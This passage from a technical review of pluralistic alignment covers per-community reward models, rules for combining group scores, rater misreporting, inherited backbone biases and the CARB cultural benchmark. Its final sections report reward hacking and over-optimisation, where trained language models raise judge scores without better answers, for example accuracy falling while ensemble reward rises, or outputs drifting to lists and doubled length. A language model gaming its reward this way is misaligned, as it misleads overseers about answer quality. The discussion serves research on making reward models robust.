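On Llama, Cultural Palette beat Modular Pluralism in 15 of the 18 countries, by as much as seven points in Nigeria. When either the drafts or the merging was removed, it did worse than Modular Pluralism. Yuan, Di and colleagues also report that Modular Pluralism's answers had a correlation of −0.04 with the survey answers, compared with 0.56 for Cultural Palette. This casts doubt on the main measure, since a system can apparently score about 70 on it while its answers are almost uncorrelated with what people chose.

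### Community models as judges

The closest test of separate reward models concerns Reddit communities rather than cultures. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15 communities on topics such as gaming, science and politics. They trained models to distinguish comments scoring in their community's top 5% from those in the bottom 70%. The labels come from members' votes, so they reflect preferences much more closely than plain text does.

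The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen less popular one, so chance is 0.5. Versions of the best model trained separately for each community averaged 0.74, and one model trained on all the communities reached 0.73. Prompting a general language model reached 0.62 at best. The separate models scored only slightly higher than the pooled model, but each learned from about 4,000 comments, while the pooled model had about 60,000. A community with thousands of labels may therefore lose little by training its own model. Chile has only about 1,200 comparisons in PRISM, and Goyal and colleagues did not test how AUROC falls with fewer labels. They suggest using such models as reward models but did not test them on a chatbot's answers.

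Choosing a model from a region does not guarantee a good judge for that region. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked three American and three Chinese models to rate images of food, clothing and buildings on a five-point scale, and compared the ratings with those of five American and five Chinese annotators. On Chinese images, the American models differed from the Chinese annotators by an average of 1.00 points and from the American annotators by 1.74. For the Chinese models, the differences were 0.88 and 1.92. Both groups of models were closer to the Chinese annotators, partly because the models rarely gave low ratings, and the model's origin changed each average difference by less than 0.2 points.

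Combining regional models also does not necessarily beat using one larger model. Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, had pairs of small models debate whether behaviour in short stories was acceptable in each of 75 countries. Some of the models specialised in Korean, Chinese or Southeast Asian languages. When a pair disagreed, a larger model with 27 billion parameters decided. Debate beat both single models in 20 of 21 pairings, but matched the larger model's accuracy of 79.2% in only two. When each model could reconsider its own answer instead of debating, one pair reached 80.4%, while the larger model reached 80.1% by reconsidering its answers alone.

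### When a community should own its model

Control is therefore a stronger reason than accuracy to use a separate model. *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (Feng, Ding et al., 2025) argues that communities could train models according to their own priorities and keep private text on their own machines. A community's model would send only its comments to the main model, although an attacker might still extract some of the private text from them.

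An adapter gives a community less independence than a separate model does. It fits only one backbone, so the community needs access to that backbone's weights and has to retrain the adapter when the developer replaces the backbone. A separate model that communicates in text can work with any main model, including a closed one, as long as the developer agrees to call it. Distributional mode also requires access to the main model's answer probabilities. Where the backbone is open and stable and the community trusts the developer, an adapter offers much the same benefits and takes less compute to run.

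Updating is simple too, because the community can replace its model without changing anyone else's. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025) describes a tool of this kind for Reddit moderators. It trains a separate model on each community's votes to predict how members will receive a post or comment. A community can use a different model, such as one trained on its moderators' decisions, without changing the rest of the tool.

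A community can also withdraw its model, and the main model then stops receiving its comments. Withdrawal is harder when communities share a $B$ matrix or heads, because the community's labels have already changed weights that everyone uses. But if the developer had used the community's model as a reward model, withdrawing it would not undo its effect on the language model trained with its scores.

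Owning a model doesn't guarantee a community influence, because the main model's developer still decides which models to call and how much weight each gets. Someone also has to decide which communities may take part, since hateful groups could add models of their own, as Feng, Sorensen and colleagues warn. And many of the least represented communities have nobody who can train a language model. Feng, Ding and colleagues propose an automated system that would take a few sentences of feedback from users, find data and train a model for them. But those users would depend on whoever ran the system, and have little more control than they have over an adapter.

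## How are several groups' scores combined into one reward?

A developer who has a reward head or adapter for each group does not always need to combine the groups' scores. For a user in group $g$, the system can use only that group's score, $r_g(x,y)$, to select answers or to train the model that writes them. The groups' scores then don't need to be on the same scale. But the developer has to know the user's group, and needs either a language model for each group or one that receives the group as an input.

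The developer can also add the group's score to a common quality score:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{common}}(x,y) + \lambda\, r_g(x,y)$$

The common score rewards what all groups want, such as accuracy, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the group's own preferences. A small $\lambda$ limits the damage from a noisy head trained on few labels. If the group's head learned from ordinary comparisons, it has also learned the common preferences, so the sum counts them twice. RBD avoids this by fitting only each user's deviation from the common reward.

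Sometimes a single language model has to serve every group, because the user's group is unknown or because all groups will read its output. The groups' scores then have to be combined into one score.

### One example under three rules

If group $g$ has weight $w_g$ and the weights sum to 1, the weighted mean and the worst-off group's score are

$$R_{\text{mean}}(x,y)=\sum_g w_g\, r_g(x,y), \qquad R_{\text{min}}(x,y)=\min_g r_g(x,y)$$

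These weights compare groups with each other, unlike LoRe's weights over shared heads. A voting rule ignores the size of the scores and uses only each group's ranking. Under the Borda count, an answer earns a point for every other answer that the group ranks below it:

$$R_{\text{Borda}}(x,y)=\sum_g w_g\,\big|\{y' : r_g(x,y') < r_g(x,y)\}\big|$$

The table applies all three rules to three answers.

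| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, weight 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | A |
| Group 2, weight 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | B |
| Group 3, weight 0.1 | −2 | −0.5 | 0.4 | C |
| Weighted mean | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.31 | A |
| Worst-off group's score | −2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | C |
| Borda count | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | B |

Answer A wins under the weighted mean because the largest group scores it so highly. C wins under the worst-off rule because no group scores it below 0.3, although it is the largest group's last choice. B wins the Borda count because it is no group's last choice, even though A would beat it by 60% to 40% in a direct vote.

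The value of $\lambda$ can matter just as much. If the weighted mean is the common score for a user from group 3, A wins when $\lambda$ is below 0.14, B wins between 0.14 and 0.53, and C wins above 0.53.

### What the size of a score means

Multiplying group 2's scores by three leaves that group's ranking unchanged but raises B's weighted mean to 1.27, while A's stays at 1.00. B now wins, so the developer needs to know which version of group 2's scores is right.

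In the Bradley–Terry model, the size of a score gap reflects how consistently raters choose. Group 2's original gap of 0.8 between B and A means that its raters pick B 69% of the time, while a gap of 2.4 means 92%. Raters might choose more consistently because they care more, but they might also be more careful or agree more with each other. An evenly divided group has a gap of zero, the same as a group that doesn't care. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) makes a related point about models with a list of weights for each rater, where the overall size of the weights reflects how reliably that person picks the answer they prefer.

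Raters also compare only answers to the same prompt, so for each prompt, a developer can add any constant to a group's scores without changing the fit to the labels. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes a similar point about separate domains, where utilities can't be meaningfully compared if no rater compared items across them. Adding a constant shifts the weighted mean of every answer to a prompt equally, so the same answer stays on top, but it can change which answer the worst-off rule selects. If we add 3 to group 3's scores, the lowest scores become 0 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.3 for C, so the rule selects B.

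| Rule | Original winner | Group 2's scores tripled | 3 added to group 3's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | A | B | A |
| Worst-off group's score | C | C | B |
| Borda count | B | B | B |

More comparisons would not solve this problem. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always rank options correctly by people's average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that leaving the grant out benefits 70% of users by 1 point and harms the other 30% by 4 points. Average utility falls by 0.5, but the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 52% of choices will favour leaving it out. A population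 in which everyone slightly preferred the omission would produce the same 52%.

### Does normalising the scores help?

A developer could rescale each group's scores for a prompt so that its least favourite answer gets 0 and its favourite gets 1. This removes both the arbitrary constant and the arbitrary scale. In the example, the weighted means become 0.60 for A, 0.61 for B and 0.21 for C, so B wins. Tripling group 2's scores first doesn't change this. B also wins under the worst-off rule, because A and C each get 0 from at least one group.

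Rescaling each group's scores to a common scale for each prompt assumes that every group cares equally about every prompt. A group with scores of 0.01, 0 and −0.01 would count as much as one with scores of 3, 0 and −3. If the first group has few labels, its small differences may be only noise, which rescaling magnifies. The result also depends on which answers are available, because adding one that a group hates compresses the differences between that group's other rescaled scores.

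Using one scale factor per group for all prompts would preserve differences between prompts, so a group could still have more influence on topics where its raters choose consistently. But the factor would depend on which prompts were selected, and it wouldn't fix the constants. Nash's bargaining rule, which Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) discuss in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, doesn't require a choice of scale. It multiplies the groups' gains over their lowest scores, so rescaling one group's scores multiplies every answer's product by the same number. B has the highest product in the example, but the products depend on each group's worst answer.

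Asking for ratings instead of comparisons doesn't make groups' scores comparable either. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out that on a scale from 0 to 100, one person may use only 0 to 10 and another only 90 to 100. Raj's correction can align how people use the scale, but it cannot show whether a ten-point difference matters equally to two people.

More detailed data could help with some rules for combining scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews results showing that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly divided one. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the distribution of preferences. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strong a preference is. A developer who stores only pooled country labels loses the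 record of which choices came from the same person, which these methods need.

### A pooled model's hidden weights

A pooled reward model also combines groups, even though its developer never writes down a rule. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that it learns an average of the groups' preferences:

$$p(y\succ y') = \sum_g \eta_g\, p_g(y\succ y')$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ that prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $\eta_g$ is the group's share of the feedback. If everyone in PRISM supplied the same number of labels, Chile's weight would be about 4%, and countries without participants, such as India, would have a weight of zero. Data preparation also changes the weights, because raters who score more answers at a time provide more pairs.

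Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, defined here as the average probability that an answer wins against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons drawn evenly from all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, the model's average predicted win rate for each answer equals its actual average win rate. Since a higher score means a higher predicted win rate, ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

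If raters in the example always follow their group's ranking, and the groups supply 60%, 30% and 10% of the labels, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 65% and C wins 25%. The pooled model therefore scores B highest, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to pick an answer that beats every other one in direct votes. If raters instead choose with the probabilities that their group's scores imply, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 53%, so A comes first. Noise in raters' choices can therefore change which answer the pooled model scores highest, even when each group's ranking stays the same.

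The ranking also depends on which answers are in the training data. If the language model also writes a near-copy of A, which every group ranks just below A, then A wins 73% of its comparisons and B wins 57%. A now comes first even if raters are perfectly consistent. Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem arises naturally with language models, which often write many versions of the same answer. One fix is to give less weight to answers that resemble many others, but this requires choosing how to measure resemblance.

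Many developers ask several people about each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule from Borda to Copeland, which counts how many other answers an answer beats by majority vote. In the example, group 1 would decide every label, and the other 40% of raters would have no influence.

Halpern and colleagues report that a pooled linear head on a fixed backbone can misrank two answers even when every rater agrees on their order, because the same few weights have to fit all the other pairs as well. Separate heads can also prevent this error, because a weighted mean of the heads ranks a pair correctly whenever each group's own head does.

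### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues used raters simulated by GPT-4 to test how each group's share of the labels affects a pooled reward model. With equal numbers of raters from two groups, the model's accuracy was 67% for the first group and 70% for the second. When the first group had ten times as many raters, accuracy was 72% for the first group and 42%, worse than chance, for the second.

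Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, first trains a reward model for each group. It can do this without knowing who belongs where, by repeatedly assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices and then retraining each model on its raters. It then trains the language model $\pi$ towards

$$\max_\pi\ \min_g\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$

with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. At each step, the method calculates every group's average reward and trains only on the score of the group with the lowest average. A group can therefore lose on one prompt and gain on another. Even on one prompt, a mixture can do better than a single answer. In the example, giving answer C 93% of the time and B 7% raises the lowest average reward from 0.30 to 0.34.

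The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, judging by the second group's preferences, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. The experiment used three pairs of groups.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, ten times as many raters in the first group | 45.1 | 46.0 | 45.0 |
| Pooled, equal numbers | 52.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 60.0 | 56.0 | 55.6 |

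MaxMin-RLHF's reward models apparently learned from equal numbers of raters, so the fair comparison is with the balanced pooled model, which it leads by 8, 2 and 3 points. With only 50 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about seven points. Balancing the labels alone produced nearly two-thirds of the average improvement over the unbalanced model. MaxMin-RLHF did not hurt the first group, whose win rates were also slightly higher than with balanced pooled training.

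Intermediate rules exist as well. Park and colleagues use a formula that gives every rater equal weight. With group weights added, it is

$$R_\alpha(x,y) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\sum_g w_g\, e^{\alpha r_g(x,y)}\Big)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this becomes the weighted mean, and as $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the worst-off group's score. At $\alpha=-1$, the example gives −0.11 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.31 for C, so B wins. Somewhere between −2 and −3, the winner changes to C. Park and colleagues show that their formula satisfies six standard conditions from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. One condition is that adding the same constant to everyone's scores should not change the choice. But adding a different constant to each group's scores can change it, and comparisons do not determine those constants. In their aggregation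 experiment, they combined scores for a summary's accuracy, coverage and coherence, and reported only sample outputs.

In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) tested aggregation with countries as the groups. They trained small language models (0.6 to 3 billion parameters) to predict how people in each country answer survey questions. A country's reward measures how close the model's prediction is to the expected distribution of answers. Every reward lies between 0 and 1 by design, which avoids the arbitrary scales of Bradley–Terry scores, but a reward of 0.8 may not mean the same level of satisfaction in two countries.

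Their method gives more weight to countries that have done badly so far. With $h_g$ as the running average of country $g$'s reward, the weight is

$$\alpha_g \propto e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}$$

so a country whose average is 0.1 lower gets 2.7 times the weight. When the model predicted answer distributions, this approach gave the best results on the country data for both the average and the worst-off country, with all three language models. For the largest gain, Srewa and colleagues report a worst-group score 28% above that of plain averaging. Training only on the lowest reward did worse, even for the worst-off country. They attribute this to discarding the other groups' rewards. Where countries agree, those rewards could help the worst-off country too.

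The targets were another model's predictions of each country's opinions, so the experiment shows how aggregation rules behave during training more than how satisfied people would be. Adaptive weights also did not always do best. On a survey of US demographic groups, the smallest model averaged 0.823 with the worst-off rule and 0.780 with adaptive weights.

### When a small group's noisy score decides

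Under the worst-off rule, a small group's low score can determine the combined reward, even though that group's scores are usually the least reliable. Suppose group 3 has so few labels that each of its scores has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, while the other groups' scores are exact. B then overtakes C about a third of the time under the worst-off rule. The weighted mean multiplies the same errors by 0.1, so B overtakes A only about 7% of the time.

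Adding groups makes this worse. If an answer's true score is 0 for each of twenty groups, but each estimate has a standard error of 0.5, the lowest estimate will average about −0.9. The rule then penalises answers for random error in one group's estimate. MaxMin-RLHF reduces random error by averaging over many prompts. But if an arbitrary constant makes one group's head give consistently low scores, training could keep prioritising that group however well it is already served.

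Shrinking each group's scores towards the common score reduces the noise but can also remove the objection that the worst-off rule was meant to protect. If group 3's own scores get a weight of 0.3 and the weighted mean gets 0.7, its score for B rises from −0.5 to 0.40. B then wins under the worst-off rule, even though group 3's opinion of B has not changed.

The developer could merge small groups until each has enough labels. But *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that coarse groups can hide disagreement within them, while very narrow ones have too little data. The choice of groups matters especially under the worst-off rule, because a minority inside a merged group loses its veto. A moderate $\alpha$ in Park and colleagues' formula, or a minimum number of labels before a group can decide the outcome, would be safer than always using the lowest group score.

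### Raters can gain by misreporting

Raters who know the rule can sometimes get a better result by giving false answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count creates this incentive, so pooled training creates it too. With consistent raters, group 1 in the example loses because B wins 65% of its comparisons and A wins 60%. If just over a sixth of group 1's raters claim to prefer C to B, B's win rate falls below 60% and A comes first. Under the weighted mean, group 2's raters could get the same effect as tripling their scores by hiding their disagreements and choosing more consistently.

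Park and colleagues show that one person can manipulate a worst-off rule. Raters give each of two answers a probability showing how strongly they favour it. The rule takes the lowest probability each answer received and rescales the two to sum to 1. If one rater reports 0.6 for the first answer and everyone else reports 0.2, the combined result for that answer is one-third. By reporting 13/15 instead, that rater raises the result to exactly 0.6. This works however many other raters there are.

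They propose charging each rater for the harm their report causes the others, measured by how far it moves the result away from what the others reported. Honest reporting is then each rater's best strategy. The proof assumes that all raters would pay the same amount to avoid the same disagreement, which is doubtful when some live in rich countries and others in poor ones. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies raters who care about the final language model's behaviour and not just the estimated reward. Neither Siththaranjan and colleagues nor Park and colleagues measured how often real raters misreport. Most paid raters probably have little reason to, but an organised community might if it knows its labels will train a widely used chatbot.

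### Freedman's case for an explicit vote

Freedman argues that developers should aggregate preferences openly, so that people can inspect, debate and change the aggregation rule. Freedman's system fits personal weights over a few shared heads, much as LoRe does but with negative weights allowed. The resulting personal reward models form a "jury". Each model ranks several candidate answers, and a voting rule selects the winner from the rankings alone, so the size of a model's scores doesn't matter. To follow changes in society, the developer periodically fits weights for new raters and removes the oldest models from the jury, without retraining the shared heads.

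The experiment used simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Freedman specified how much each century's people valued six moral qualities, such as care, equality and authority, then had juries of 30 vote on answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Four voting rules chose the same answer in seven of nine cases when all jurors came from one century, but on only one of three questions when the jury mixed all three centuries.

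On gender equality, for example, two rules chose the sixteenth-century jury's favourite for the mixed jury, while the Borda count and Copeland's rule chose the twentieth-century jury's. The result also depended on which jurors were drawn. Over 200 random draws of the mixed jury, the most frequent winner under plurality voting won only 55% of the time. The test used three questions and invented moral weights, so it can't show how often real cultures would produce such conflicts. But the results fit the three-group example, where the choice of rule matters because the groups disagree.

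Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices. Adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't change the outcome, which is an advantage over the Borda count when a language model writes the candidate answers. But in the three-group example, A would win immediately with 60% of first choices, and group 3's strong dislike of A would not affect the result.

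A vote also selects a finished answer and doesn't by itself provide a reward for training. A developer could use the Borda points as the reward, but an answer's reward would then depend on the other answers in the batch.

### Who sets the weights?

With equal weights in the example, the weighted mean is 0 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.33 for C, so B wins. Equal weights give every group the same influence regardless of size, so across countries a resident of Iceland would have thousands of times as much influence as a resident of India. Population weights give every person the same influence, so India and China together would have about a third of the total. Weighting by label count equalizes neither groups nor people, since the counts mainly reflect where the developer recruited raters and how much each rater labeled.

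In published experiments, the researchers choose the weights. In a product, the developer would normally choose them, along with the groups, the combining rule and the candidate answers. Freedman presents the jury's composition and the voting rule as settings for the system's operator to adjust. Making these settings explicit lets others scrutinize the operator's choices, but it doesn't give the groups the power to make them.

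*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that each rule expresses a different moral priority, and that in high-stakes uses, choosing one may need to be justified through public participation or an institution, in addition to good predictive performance. It applies the same standard to safety limits, which can exclude some populations' preferred answers more often than others'. At a minimum, a developer could publish each group's weight and number of labels, and report how often the winning answer changes under another reasonable rule. Raters in Chile, for example, could then see that their weight was 4% and object if they thought it was too low.

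## Which biases does a shared backbone pass to every group?

Heads on one backbone can easily share errors, and no rule for combining their scores removes an error they all share. If every group's head overrates fluent English, for example, the weighted mean, the lowest score and a vote among the heads will tend to overrate it too.

### How one flaw reaches every head

A linear head can only reweight the numbers that the backbone supplies. Write those numbers as the features the backbone ought to compute, $e^*(x,y)$, plus an error $\varepsilon(x,y)$. Group $g$'s score is then

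$$r_g(x,y) = w_g\cdot e^*(x,y) + w_g\cdot \varepsilon(x,y)$$

The error $\varepsilon$ is the same for every group, but each group's head multiplies it by that group's weights. Suppose one of the backbone's outputs should measure how respectful an answer is, but the backbone also adds half a point to it for each point of English fluency. Group A gives this output a weight of 2, and group B gives it a weight of 1. If two answers are equally respectful and one is a point more fluent, A's head scores the more fluent answer 1 point higher and B's head scores it 0.5 points higher, even if neither group cares about fluency. A head with a weight of −1 would score it 0.5 points lower.

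If the backbone also tracks fluency separately, a head can cancel the flaw by giving fluency a negative weight. But to learn that weight, it needs labeled pairs in which the more respectful answer is the less fluent one. Language models wrote all of PRISM's answers, almost all in English, so such pairs are probably rare for every country. RBD's common direction, which produced all of its accuracy gain on real users, could also contain this kind of shortcut.

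An adapter inside the backbone can reduce $\varepsilon$ itself, but it needs the same informative pairs, and probably more of them.

### Values inherited from pretraining

Training different backbones on the same labels is one way to measure a backbone's influence. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, after studying ten existing reward models built on the language models Llama and Gemma. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to each of 54 prompts, such as a request to name the greatest thing ever in one word.

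Llama-based models ranked words about individual agency, such as "freedom" and "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five relationship words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model. The probabilities that the pretrained language models assigned to these words showed the same pattern before any preference training.

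Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with rank-32 LoRA adapters. On a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two backbones narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. Mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs or more in their experiments. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

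These adapters learned from pooled labels, and the tests compared words rather than countries, so applying the results to cultural groups is an inference. Chile's roughly 1,200 comparisons in PRISM are about 1% of 100,000, and even Community Alignment averages only 47,000 per country. A country's own adapter would therefore probably keep much of its backbone's bias. Training the Chilean adapter on two different backbones would reveal that bias, but comparing the Chilean and Canadian adapters on the same backbone would not, because both would have it.

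### CARB

The most direct evidence about cultures comes from the Cultural Awareness Reward modeling Benchmark (CARB). *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* introduced it in 2025 (published at ICLR 2026). For each of the 8,576 questions, a reward model has to pick the one culturally correct answer out of four, so chance is 25%. The questions cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and figurative language. They are in ten languages, each representing one culture. Arabic, for example, represents Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan.

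The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the best models. Two are language models that compare the answers in writing, and two have an ordinary reward head.

| Model | Type | English | German | Arabic | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Written judgement | 71.5 | 83.4 | 69.9 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Written judgement | 71.5 | 85.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward head | 75.9 | 78.1 | 67.6 | 73.0 |
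| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Reward head | 77.5 | 75.3 | 66.9 | 71.0 |

The models with reward heads did better in English but worse on average. Arabic was the hardest language, and no model scored above 70.4 on it. Values were the hardest domain and safety the easiest.

CARB tests knowledge about a culture more than the preferences of its members. Language models wrote the correct answers from reference material about the culture in question, and the wrong answers from material about another one. In one question, the model has to judge how a Japanese person would rate the claim that science makes life healthier and easier. The correct answer gives the claim about 8 out of 10, in line with survey results for Japan, and the three wrong answers reject it. A Japanese rater who agreed with one of those three would count as mistaken.

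The researchers also edited correct answers in Chinese, Arabic and Spanish to see what changed their scores. One edit changed the content, for instance from saying that Chinese people value group harmony to saying that they value individual independence. Three surface edits removed the culture's name, translated the answer into another language, or rephrased it. A good judge's scores should change most after the content edit. Among five models with reward heads, this was true only of the one with the highest CARB score. The scores of the other four changed more after the surface edits, as did those of three of the five language-model judges. However, some surface edits can make an answer worse. The researchers acknowledge that an answer without the culture's name is less clear, and that models rarely train on answers in a different language from the prompt.

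Another test compared scores for the same answer in ten languages. A reward model built on Qwen was most consistent with Chinese prompts, while those built on Llama and Gemma leaned towards English. The researchers suspect that this reflects the languages in each backbone's pretraining data, but the reward models also differ in other ways, so the cause is uncertain. If they are right, every country's head on a Llama backbone would start out leaning towards English, and PRISM's English labels could not correct it.

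A reward model's weaknesses on CARB also carry over to language models trained on its scores. The researchers trained a language model against each of 17 reward models. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the language models' results on cultural tests, while the reward models' scores on M-RewardBench, a translated general benchmark, explained less than 10%.

### Think-as-Locals

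The researchers' remedy is Think-as-Locals, the judge mentioned earlier that writes cultural criteria before its verdict. In training, the judge gains a point for a correct verdict and loses one for a wrong one. A second reward term favors reasoning that makes the correct verdict more probable than it was without it.

The table shows accuracy on CARB's Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions when the researchers applied the same training to four backbones.

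| Backbone | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.6 | 78.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.7 | 49.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.1 | 46.6 |

Training improved every backbone, but the trained Llama and Mistral judges still scored well below the untrained Qwen judge. They also scored below the trained Qwen judge in all three languages, so the choice of backbone affected all three cultures.

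Much of the 16-point gain on Qwen may come from the training data. When the researchers retrained another judge, RM-R1, on comparable data, its score rose from 54.6 to 75.5, only about three points below Think-as-Locals. Nearly half of the 34,652 training items came from the process that produced CARB, so the gain on other cultural questions could be smaller. The Qwen judge gained 3.3 points on M-RewardBench.

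The judge has no separate weights for any culture, so these results suggest that better training of the shared model can achieve a lot when the input makes the culture clear and the answer depends on knowledge. A separate head could not supply missing knowledge. But CARB doesn't include cases where two groups want different answers to the same prompt, which are the cases separate heads are meant for. The researchers also did not compare their judge with per-culture adapters or heads.

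### Agreement among heads

A high score from every country's head may not be a good reason to trust an answer more. This caution comes from research on ensembles, which combine several reward models so that their errors cancel out, though none of the studies below used cultural groups.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sample of text they learned from. They turned each into five reward models, using the same preference labels. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But when one was used to pick the best of several answers, other reward models from the same pretraining run rated that answer higher than those from different runs did.

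Combining reward models from different runs helped. When an average of five reward models chose among candidate summaries, its choices beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time if the five came from different runs and 87.3% if they came from one run, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. But some errors remained in every ensemble. About 8% of the chatbot answers in the preference data were lists, but a model trained against five reward models from different runs gave lists about half the time. In the summary task, the summaries doubled in length.

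A slight preference in the labels can produce such large changes. Suppose raters compare answers of three and five sentences and pick the longer one 60% of the time. A head that rewards each extra sentence equally learns a reward gap of 0.4 between them, or 0.2 per sentence. It scores a 20-sentence answer 3 points above a five-sentence one and predicts that 95% of raters would prefer it, although no rater saw an answer that long. If every country's labels slightly favour longer answers, every country's head will make this error.

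Linear heads on one frozen backbone share even more than Eisenstein and colleagues' models from a single run, whose internal layers could change separately. But each country's head learns from different people, so some of their errors should differ. Giving each ensemble member its own adapter as well as its own head may also help, and *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes ensembles with and without separate adapters. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), earlier work found LoRA ensembles more effective than linear ones against reward hacking, in which a language model raises its score without giving better answers.

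*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies to judges the same correction that reduces the effective number of test pairs from one conversation. If $J$ judges have errors of equal size and an average correlation of $\rho$, they count as $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty countries' heads would count as 1.9 judges, and adding more countries would never raise this above 2. In one of the paper's tests, four real judges counted as about 1.5.

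They also prove that the judges' own scores can't reveal an error they all share. If every head overrates lists by one point, their scores match those of perfect heads in a world where lists really are one point better. Comparing heads reveals only the errors that differ between them. Finding a shared error requires outside evidence, such as new ratings from people.

Using unrelated backbones reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more mistakes when they had the same developer or base architecture, but that accurate models also tended to share mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of four models from different families, including the model being trained. The average reward kept rising while that model's accuracy on maths problems fell.

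*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains from training carry over to the true reward when the reward model is close enough to it, and uses this to explain why ensembles reduce reward hacking. But averaging an ensemble's scores brings the result closer to the true reward only by cancelling errors that vary between members.

The judges in these studies are all meant to measure the same quality, whereas heads for different countries are meant to disagree when people in those countries do. If the Chilean, Israeli and Canadian heads all favour an answer, the cause could be a preference shared by people in the three countries or a flaw shared by the heads.

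### Training hard against a head with few labels

Selecting answers by a noisy score favours answers whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose the true rewards of a language model's answers to a prompt are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a group's head adds independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0. The table shows the average result of picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers.

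| Standard deviation of the head's error | Score of the chosen answer | True reward of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 |

The less accurate head gives twice the score to an answer that is half as good, so a developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that the group with the fewest labels was served best.

Experiments with simulated raters are consistent with this. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), reward models of every size were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. More data improved the true reward after training and reduced over-optimisation, in which further training raises the score but not the quality. Four times as much data helped, but four passes through the same data did not. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Farias (2026) derives a formula that predicts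 the true reward from the amount of preference data and how far the language model may drift from its starting point. The formula explains 97–99% of the variation in tests where a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels.

Chile's 1,200 comparisons fall below the 2,000 mark, but that threshold may not apply to a country's head. The models in the 2022 experiments had to learn to judge answers from their comparisons, whereas Oh and colleagues' country models started from a reward model that was already 62.55% accurate. A head that learns only a small deviation from a good common reward can't go as far wrong. Shenfeld and colleagues found something similar for individual users. Answers optimised against a separate reward model for each user did poorly when the user had given few labels, while their shared heads raised the win rate on PRISM by around 10% over a pooled model. A developer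 could also allow less drift from the original language model for countries with fewer labels. Farias's formula supports this precaution, but nobody has tested it on countries.

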